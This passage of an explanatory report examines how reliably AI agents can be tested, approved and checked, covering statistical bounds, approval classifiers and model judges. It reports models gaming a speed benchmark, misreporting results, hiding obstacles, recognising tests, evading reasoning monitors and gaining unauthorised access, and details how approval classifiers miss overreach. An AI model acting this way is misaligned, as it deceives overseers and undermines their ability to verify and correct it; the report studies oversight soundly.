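| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 75 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 750 |

After 30,000 clean trials, the firm could still have a serious error every day. Leaving the $50,000 payments unreviewed is justified only if the error rate is below one in 50,000, and the firm would need 150,000 clean trials to show that.

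An agent's true failure rate must also be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing such a test. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 actions has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the firm would need about 47,000 trials in total to support a rate of one in 10,000.

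The trials must also be independent. Running 300 invoices 100 times each gives 30,000 results, but if the agent handles a given invoice the same way every time, the firm has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%.

The bound also depends on someone noticing the failures. If reviewers catch only a share d of them, it becomes 3/(dn). In the test of planted dangerous commands, people caught 13.6%. At that rate, 30,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of about seven in 10,000, not much better than the one in 1,000 that the firm started with.

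The same arithmetic applies to published safety scores. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but zero failures in 100 trials would still allow a true failure rate as high as 3%, and zero in 1,000 would allow 0.3%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Fortune (2026) about another result in GPT-6 Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. They said OpenAI had not given the number of items in an internal hallucination test, and without it readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

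### Where testing runs out

Software engineers had this problem long before there were AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 machines. Both papers concluded that testing could not establish such high reliability.

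Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular workaround, combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying the rates assumes that the programs fail independently, and testing that assumption is as infeasible as testing the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini also found that, for an observer who knows nothing else about a system, t hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another t hours without one. More generally, the chance of s further hours without a failure is t/(t + s). By this formula, if the 200-agent firm had three days (30,000 actions) without a failure, it would have a 75% chance of getting through the fourth day without one and a 50% chance of getting through the sixth.

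One reply is that an assessor usually has evidence besides the test results. Suppose a firm is 90% sure before testing that an agent fails only once in a million actions, but sees a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of the flaw falls to about 0.6%. If the flaw caused a failure only once in 10,000 actions, the same trials would reduce its chance only to about 7.6%. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends on how good that evidence is. For conventional software, it may include a mathematical proof or an unusually simple design. Littlewood and Strigini thought that even these could support only modest claims. Nobody can yet give a comparable proof for a language model, though the record of similar models offers some evidence.

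Another reply is to start small. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) worked out the mathematics for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*. Running a few cars for a short time requires less evidence of safety than running a large fleet, and if those cars have no accidents, that record helps to justify the next stage. The firm could similarly begin with ten agents, which together take 500 actions a day, and have people review every action. It would reach 30,000 trials in 60 days, and could set rules in advance for when to give the agents more autonomy.

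The 1993 argument also applies less strongly to most office work. Errors there rarely endanger lives, so a firm can accept failure rates far above one in a billion. Agents are also easier to test than aircraft, which have to fly, because they can do thousands of simulated tasks in parallel. The results are useful only if the simulation resembles the real work.

### From the test to real work

The bound holds only for tasks like those in the test. Suppose the 30,000 clean trials were all domestic invoices, and foreign ones later make up 2% of the firm's actions. If the agent makes a serious error on one foreign invoice in 100, the firm has two serious errors a day from these alone, twice the number the test seemed to allow for the whole firm. The tools can also change, for example when a supplier renames a database field or writes dates differently, which is why Rabanser and colleagues recommend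 repeating tests at regular intervals.

When a new model replaces an old one, most of the evidence about the old model's reliability becomes only indirect evidence about the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work, so a firm that relied on its agents to report problems would have been worse off after the update. They also became easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, and OpenAI adjusted them in response. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so a firm that began a 60-day trial when the older model came out would have had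 15 days to use the result before the newer one arrived.

Tests are especially weak evidence about rare, severe harms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as severe.

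Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about two per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than one per 100 million, or about 2,500 times lower. The difference comes almost entirely from which transcripts Anthropic counted. Most of the 481 million showed no sign of internet access, so they offered little opportunity for this kind of harm. A firm should count only the occasions when an agent could have done the damage. An agent that has never deleted the wrong customer record may have had permission to delete records only a few dozen times.

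Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note acknowledging that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better in the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this awareness in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. According to the news site Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research later found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the awareness might only have become less visible.

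In November 2026, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future models in the series to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. This awareness is already hard to measure, because testers can count only the cases in which a model states that it recognizes a test.

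Suppose a model recognises a share q of its n tests as tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other (1 − q)n tests show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested, so the bound on its failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − q)n). If the model recognises 90% of tests, 30,000 clean trials count as only 3,000, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no bound. A tester needs to know q to make this correction.

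A model that recognises a test would not necessarily behave worse outside it. Anthropic maintained that its assessment of Sonnet 4.5 was still sound, though it told Fortune that its scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic. Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

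More realistic tests should help. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misconduct by simulating deployment with its own staff's Codex traffic. A trial on real work, with people reviewing the results, avoids artificial scenarios. Even then, a model might behave better while it has reason to think someone is watching.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When the possible harm is a catastrophe, a developer cannot measure reliability by waiting for failures and counting them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic instead drew on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it had trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. It argued from this evidence that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims or conduct that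 a model's developer did not intend) that it did not know about. It also considered its safeguards somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating of this risk rose from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring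 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

One can consistently accept the conclusion and reject much of the evidence for it, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions. METR had already raised the concern about test recognition in an earlier review, published in March, of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, where it was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic (METR, 2026).

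An argument that an agent is safe because it lacks a capability no longer holds once the agent gains it. An agent that has done no harm because it could not use the payment system needs testing again once it can. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published the same month, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

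## Approving actions before they happen

Testing estimates how often an agent will fail, while approval makes it possible to stop a particular failure before it does harm. The agent proposes an action, the harness pauses, and a person or a program decides whether the action goes ahead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares the designs in use. An approval request may cover a single action, a whole plan or a finished set of changes to a program. Some systems request approval before every action, and others only when an agent needs to go beyond limits the user has set.

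In the simplest design, a person decides whether to allow each action. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began having a second model decide instead for most subscribers.

### How well people review

Anthropic based the change partly on an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work with an agent and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It relies on a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each action.

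Anthropic also found that testers got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is called approval fatigue. After many similar and mostly harmless requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve. At one request a minute, a reviewer in the 200-agent firm would reach the fiftieth within the first hour. If the firm's 25 reviewers caught 13.6% of serious errors, they would miss 8.6 of the ten each day, and at 5% they would miss 9.5.

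The testers added very little to the classifier. They blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The experiment may understate how careful developers are with real projects, because the testers worked in an artificial codebase where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product, against dangerous commands it had chosen. The result covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

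Evidence from ordinary use is mixed. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but that rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer in the 200-agent firm would approve 99.9%. Users' settings are better evidence of how carefully they review. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the software not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

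Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But most adjusted their attention to the risk, and 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These findings are self-reported, and respondents probably overstated how careful they were.

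Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison doesn't rely on the artificial codebase, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. The results also depend on a model's grading of the harm.

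People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people with no professional software background to supervise a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Those who approved each of the 18 actions separately blocked 60% of the seven that went beyond the assigned task. The descriptions were plain, the session was short, and overreach was frequent. Some of the overreach was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed.

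### An automated approver

The details of auto mode come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. The first layer is a set of rules that allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading or searching a file, along with any narrow exceptions the user has added. Auto mode ignores user rules broad enough to permit almost any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the later checks.

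Riskier actions go to a fast filter, a model that answers only yes or no. It is instructed to block when in doubt. An action runs if the filter allows it. If the filter flags it, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the system uses the slower reasoning only on the few that do not.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, for instance by claiming the user has already agreed. It removes tool results because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). A separate scan looks for such instructions before the agent reads them. Without the removed information, however,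 the classifier cannot tell whether an agent cancelling a job that the user never named looked up the job number or made it up.

The classifier makes two further checks when work passes between agents. When an orchestrator hands a task to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything in it would appear to have the user's authority. The classifier therefore examines the task before the hand-off, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. When the subagent finishes, the classifier examines everything the subagent did, in case something it read diverted it. If there is a problem, the orchestrator still receives the results, with a warning added.

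When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and escalates to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. False alarms alone would rarely trigger this. If each harmless action had a 0.4% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, three blocks in a row would almost never occur, so a run of blocks suggests that the agent keeps attempting a kind of action that the classifier blocks.

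OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review. It reviews actions that an agent needs to take outside its sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. OpenAI designed it to replace the human approver without giving the agent more permissions. It caught 90.3% of overeager actions, according to OpenAI figures in the blog post *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026). The two companies used different tests, so their figures don't show which reviewer is better.

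### False blocks and missed errors

A check's miss rate is the share of serious errors it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Making a check stricter usually lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The daily figures below apply those rates to the 200-agent firm.

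| | False-block rate | False blocks a day | Miss rate | Serious errors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 849 | 6.6% | 0.7 |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 40 | 17% | 1.7 |

The slower reasoning removes about 800 false blocks a day but lets through one additional serious error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the error. A firm whose agents format documents would readily accept it, while a firm whose agents send large payments might keep the stricter filter for those payments.

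Both rates are uncertain for this firm. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or about one to three missed errors a day. The false-block rate comes from ordinary coding work, but all 10,000 of the firm's daily actions change something outside the agent's workspace, so a larger share may look suspicious.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up some work, for example, does not authorise every deletion that might make it tidier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good. Anthropic said the 17% miss rate was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

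Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake. The text of a command may not reveal its effects, since the same clean-up command could remove temporary files in one project and someone's only copy of their work in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an approver that first runs each command in a sealed environment, records what changes, and then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with this approver, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. In a second test, which paired dangerous tasks with harmless ones that looked identical, it blocked only 1% of the harmless ones. This method works for changes to files, but the system can't take back a payment or an email that has left the sealed environment.

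### Ambiguous instructions

Auto mode did far worse in an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the extent or risk of the task was not. A comparable office request would be to delete the old invoices without saying how old. Auto mode allowed about four in five of the actions that went too far. It also blocked harmless actions much more often than in Anthropic's data.

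Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so they do not regard this result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. The two results are better read as miss rates for different kinds of instruction. If a quarter of the firm's serious errors came from requests this vague and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, the classifier would miss about 3.3 a day instead of 1.7. If all of them came from requests this vague, it would miss about eight. A firm cannot tell which figure applies until it knows how its staff phrase their requests.

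Apollo Research has since attacked the classifier with synthetic cases in a two-week exercise, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These results cover only deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether the classifier has improved on vague but innocent requests.

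Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection evaluation from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, so the true success rate could be as high as about 4%.

### The case for better human review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw a different lesson from the failures of human review, arguing that developers have built approval around the agent and neglected the needs of the reviewer. The reviewer has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee the consequences, often while doing their own work. Reviewing also makes people worse at it, or as the paper puts it, "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself,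 the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency in which they have to take over.

They also warn that people's approvals could create a feedback loop if developers use them to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that leave out awkward details, which would make the next review even harder.

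Some of their remedies are for developers, who can design interfaces that ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or that group related actions so people can judge them together. Others are for employers, who can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the underlying task without AI, and make sure that nobody reviews work they would profit from approving. Employers can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the 200-agent firm planted eight among each reviewer's 400 daily requests, the reviewer would see a dangerous request about every 50 requests instead of every 1,000. In 13 days the firm would have about 100 results per reviewer, enough to estimate each reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may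 start working to score well on the measure.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions that are part of a longer plan already under way. Another objection is that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences itself depends on people judging well. However, theirs is a position paper, and it does not test the remedies on people who approve agents' actions. Much of its evidence for declining skills comes from early studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's own reports.

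Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a related idea: making approval requests more informative. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with the full invoice data. A reviewer who sees only the last step cannot know this. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

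| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People took about twice as long with the better prompts as with the short description, and found them considerably more demanding. The volunteers also didn't have to stay alert through hundreds of harmless requests.

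Poor human review is therefore partly a matter of design, as Mitchell and colleagues argue. But better design alone would not make reviewing everything practical. Even with the best prompt, people rejected 14% of harmless requests, which would be about 1,400 false blocks a day in the 200-agent firm, compared with 40 for the classifier. The 14% rate might be lower where unsafe requests are rare and people are less suspicious. Good review also takes time and attention, so a firm has to reserve it for a small number of decisions.

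### From approving to interrupting

As Claude Code users gain experience, they approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt more often, which Anthropic regards as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* offers a more sceptical reading, that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Part of the change may also come from the settings, because Claude Code required approval by default at the time and users who disliked this had to turn it off.

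Users' reasons for interrupting agents suggest that many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interventions were evidently help that a better agent no longer needed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

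Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can be worth a person's time because they concern what the person wants, which is information a classifier doesn't have. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic argues from this evidence that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The company would benefit commercially from such a rule, but its tester study suggests that universal approval would add a lot of work and little safety. The argument is weaker for actions that take effect at once, such as payments, which nobody can interrupt after they have gone out. When an agent is rewriting a program, a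 developer can stop it halfway and restore the earlier version.

### Decisions that deserve a person

The earlier comparison of a $1 review with a $50,000 payment assumed that the reviewer catches every error. For a less reliable reviewer, let p be the chance that the action is a serious error, d the chance that the reviewer catches such an error, and c the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if the loss at stake exceeds c/(pd). Suppose a habitual review costs $1 and catches 13.6% of serious errors, as in the tester study. Suppose a careful review takes twice as long, so it costs $2, and catches 76%, as with the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

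| | Habitual review pays above | Careful review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier (1 action in 1,000 is a serious error) | $7,400 | $2,600 |
| Action that the classifier has allowed (about 1 in 5,900) | $43,000 | $15,000 |

On these assumptions, a careful review is better value than a quick one, and the firm should still have a person check any payment above $15,000 even after the classifier allows it. The thresholds are rough, and reviewers may find the classifier's misses especially hard to spot. In the tester study, reviewers caught only 5% of these misses, a rate that would raise the $43,000 figure to more than $110,000. Still, the calculation is consistent with Anthropic's advice that people should keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

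Plans are also worth a person's attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that reviewing a plan lets people judge the overall strategy, where they most want a say. Many of these rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but plan review is also the easiest time to settle the scope of a vague request, the kind the classifier handles worst. Approval covers only what the plan contains, so something else still has to check that the agent follows it.

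Sending every blocked action to a person would be a mistake. The classifier would block about 48 of the firm's actions a day, of which roughly eight would be serious errors. If reviewers approved dangerous requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, they would release seven of the eight. Together with the 1.7 that the classifier misses, the firm would then have about nine serious errors a day, slightly more than with human reviewers alone. Yan also found that people often approved overreach when asked. In one group, a model screened the actions first and passed all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Another group set standing rules in advance but postponed most decisions by choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They blocked only 40% of the overreach, mostly because they approved it when asked.

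It is better to let the agent look for a safer route first. OpenAI found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received. For the most dangerous actions, approval need not be available. Auto mode's classifier, for example, should never approve certain actions, such as sending confidential data outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

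If agents in the 200-agent firm resolved half of their 48 daily blocks, 24 would remain for a person. Another 20 large payments would bring the total to 44 decisions a day, fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. At five minutes each, enough time to read the history behind the request, the decisions would take one person less than four hours. No one would see the other 9,900 or so actions before they went ahead. These would include most of the serious errors the classifier had missed, which the firm could discover only afterwards.

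## Checking work after it is done

Checking completed work may catch a wrong payment in time to recall it and can expose a fault before it recurs, although it cannot prevent the original error. The checker also has more information than someone who approved the action beforehand, because the checker can inspect the outcome, but the strongest checking methods apply to the fewest tasks.

### What each kind of check can establish

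| Method | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every possible input | Whether this is the property that matters |
| Executable test | The work gives the expected result in the cases tried | All other cases |
| Comparison with records | The work agrees with a source outside the agent | Whether the source is right and complete |
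| Judgement by another model | The model found no fault | Faults the model shares or cannot recognise |
| Expert review | A qualified person found no fault | Faults the person overlooks |

A formal proof is a chain of logical steps that a small program, called a proof checker, can verify. Suppose an agent writes payment software and proves that no sequence of inputs can make it pay one invoice twice. The firm only has to read the statement that the agent proved and run the checker, without trusting the agent or following the proof. But the proof would not show that a fraudster had sent the invoice, and nobody knows how to write "the customer got a fair answer" as a formal statement.

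An executable test runs the work and compares the result with an expected one. Programmers use such tests routinely, and a spreadsheet can also include them, such as a check that debits equal credits. The tests usually cover cases somebody thought of, not a random sample of real work, so the 3/n rule does not apply to them.

Accountants have long matched payments against the purchase order and the delivery receipt. This works because different people produce the documents. If one agent makes a payment and also writes the log entry, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the payment was correct, since a misread account number would appear in both.

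A model or a person has to judge whether a report answers the question, or whether a reply will satisfy an angry customer. An expert can also question the task itself. The research group Epoch AI gives models its own employees' work and grades the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. The work would have passed a test that the experiment had finished and the percentages added up, but it took someone who knew the field to see that the setup was at fault.

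### Why some work is cheap to check

Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, while multiplying them to check the answer takes a fraction of a second. This difference in effort between producing an answer and checking it is called the generator-verifier gap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using AI to supervise AI has shown promise on tasks where the gap is wide.

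In much office work, checking a result takes almost as much effort as producing it. To confirm that a summary of a 300-page contract omits nothing important, someone has to read the contract. If an agent reports a duplicate invoice, anyone can check by looking at two documents, but if it reports that there are no duplicates, the checker has to repeat the search.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and an agent gets it right 80% of the time. The person checks every result and redoes the failures. If a check takes five minutes, the person spends an average of 17 minutes per task (5 + 0.2 × 60), 43 minutes less than doing it alone. If a check takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, and the firm would do better without the agent.

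Epoch's results show how common the second situation still is. The leading models in October 2026 met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of work, so a person still had to find and fix each mistake. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

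A firm can sometimes make work easier to check by changing what it asks for. If a report cites the source page for every figure, a checker can look up any figure in seconds, though omissions are still as hard to find as before.

### Passing a test without meeting the aim

A test measures something close to what the firm wants, so an agent can pass it without providing what the firm wants. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a short and, by its own account, tentative investigation. The researcher gave Claude Fable 5.2 the task of speeding up some software, taken from a benchmark with known flaws, and raised the target so that honest work would not easily reach it. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part that the test measured. It also tailored its optimisations to the test's examples, so a user with different data would have seen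 less of the improvement.

In other tasks, the model's descriptions of its solutions gave numbers slightly different from those in its code. The descriptions were so plausible that peralice at first suspected the grading software was raising false alarms. Similarly, Owen and Bye (2026) found that agents trying to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a recent human one, and they subtitled their paper, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A checker should therefore examine the work itself and use the agent's account as a guide to where to look.

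Keeping some tests hidden from the agent makes it harder to tailor work to them, but doesn't help if the tests check for the wrong thing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, points out that adding more models to a check does not solve this problem, because they all judge the work against a specification they did not write and cannot question. If a firm's rule is that every payment must match an invoice, three checkers will all approve a payment that matches a forged invoice. To find such gaps, the firm has to look at outcomes that nobody wrote a test for, such as complaints from suppliers.

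### Models as judges

A firm whose agents take 10,000 consequential actions a day will want a model to do most of the review. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. A judge is cheap and can assess free text, which conventional tests can't, but it has its own biases.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of Epoch's evaluation, in which none of six recent models met the employee standard and models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that reviews its own drafts may therefore keep the worse version. Greater capability doesn't seem to remove this bias. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so.

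The bias also depends on how the firm sets up the check. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* measured the chance that a model judging code rates a correct program above an incorrect one. That chance was 99% for programs from elsewhere but 89% for code the model had just written. A firm that tested its judge only on a fixed collection of other models' work would have missed the drop.

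The same research found less bias when a different model did the judging, but some favouritism remains. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 others without an answer key, then compared the marks with the models' true accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model's true accuracy was higher, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

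Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a likely reason that AI judges misgrade other models' work. When one model's answers served as the key for marking others, it passed any wrong answer that matched its own mistake and failed any right answer to a question it had got wrong. Judges therefore overrated weaker models, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. A firm that uses last year's cheaper model to check this year's agents should expect it to reject some good work. Giving the judge the purchase order or the relevant contract clause makes its task closer to a comparison with records, so its verdict depends less on what answer it would have given itself.

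### Majority voting and shared causes

If one judge is unreliable, a firm can ask several and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents each give the wrong answer 5% of the time, independently, to a question with two possible answers. The majority is wrong if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

If three agents each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time, a sevenfold improvement. But if half of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as a misleading document that all three read, all three are wrong together 2.5% of the time. In the other 97.5% of cases, each errs independently about 2.56% of the time, which keeps its total at 5%. Two or more err by coincidence in about 0.2% of all cases, so the majority is wrong about 2.7% of the time in total.

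| Number of agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.5% |

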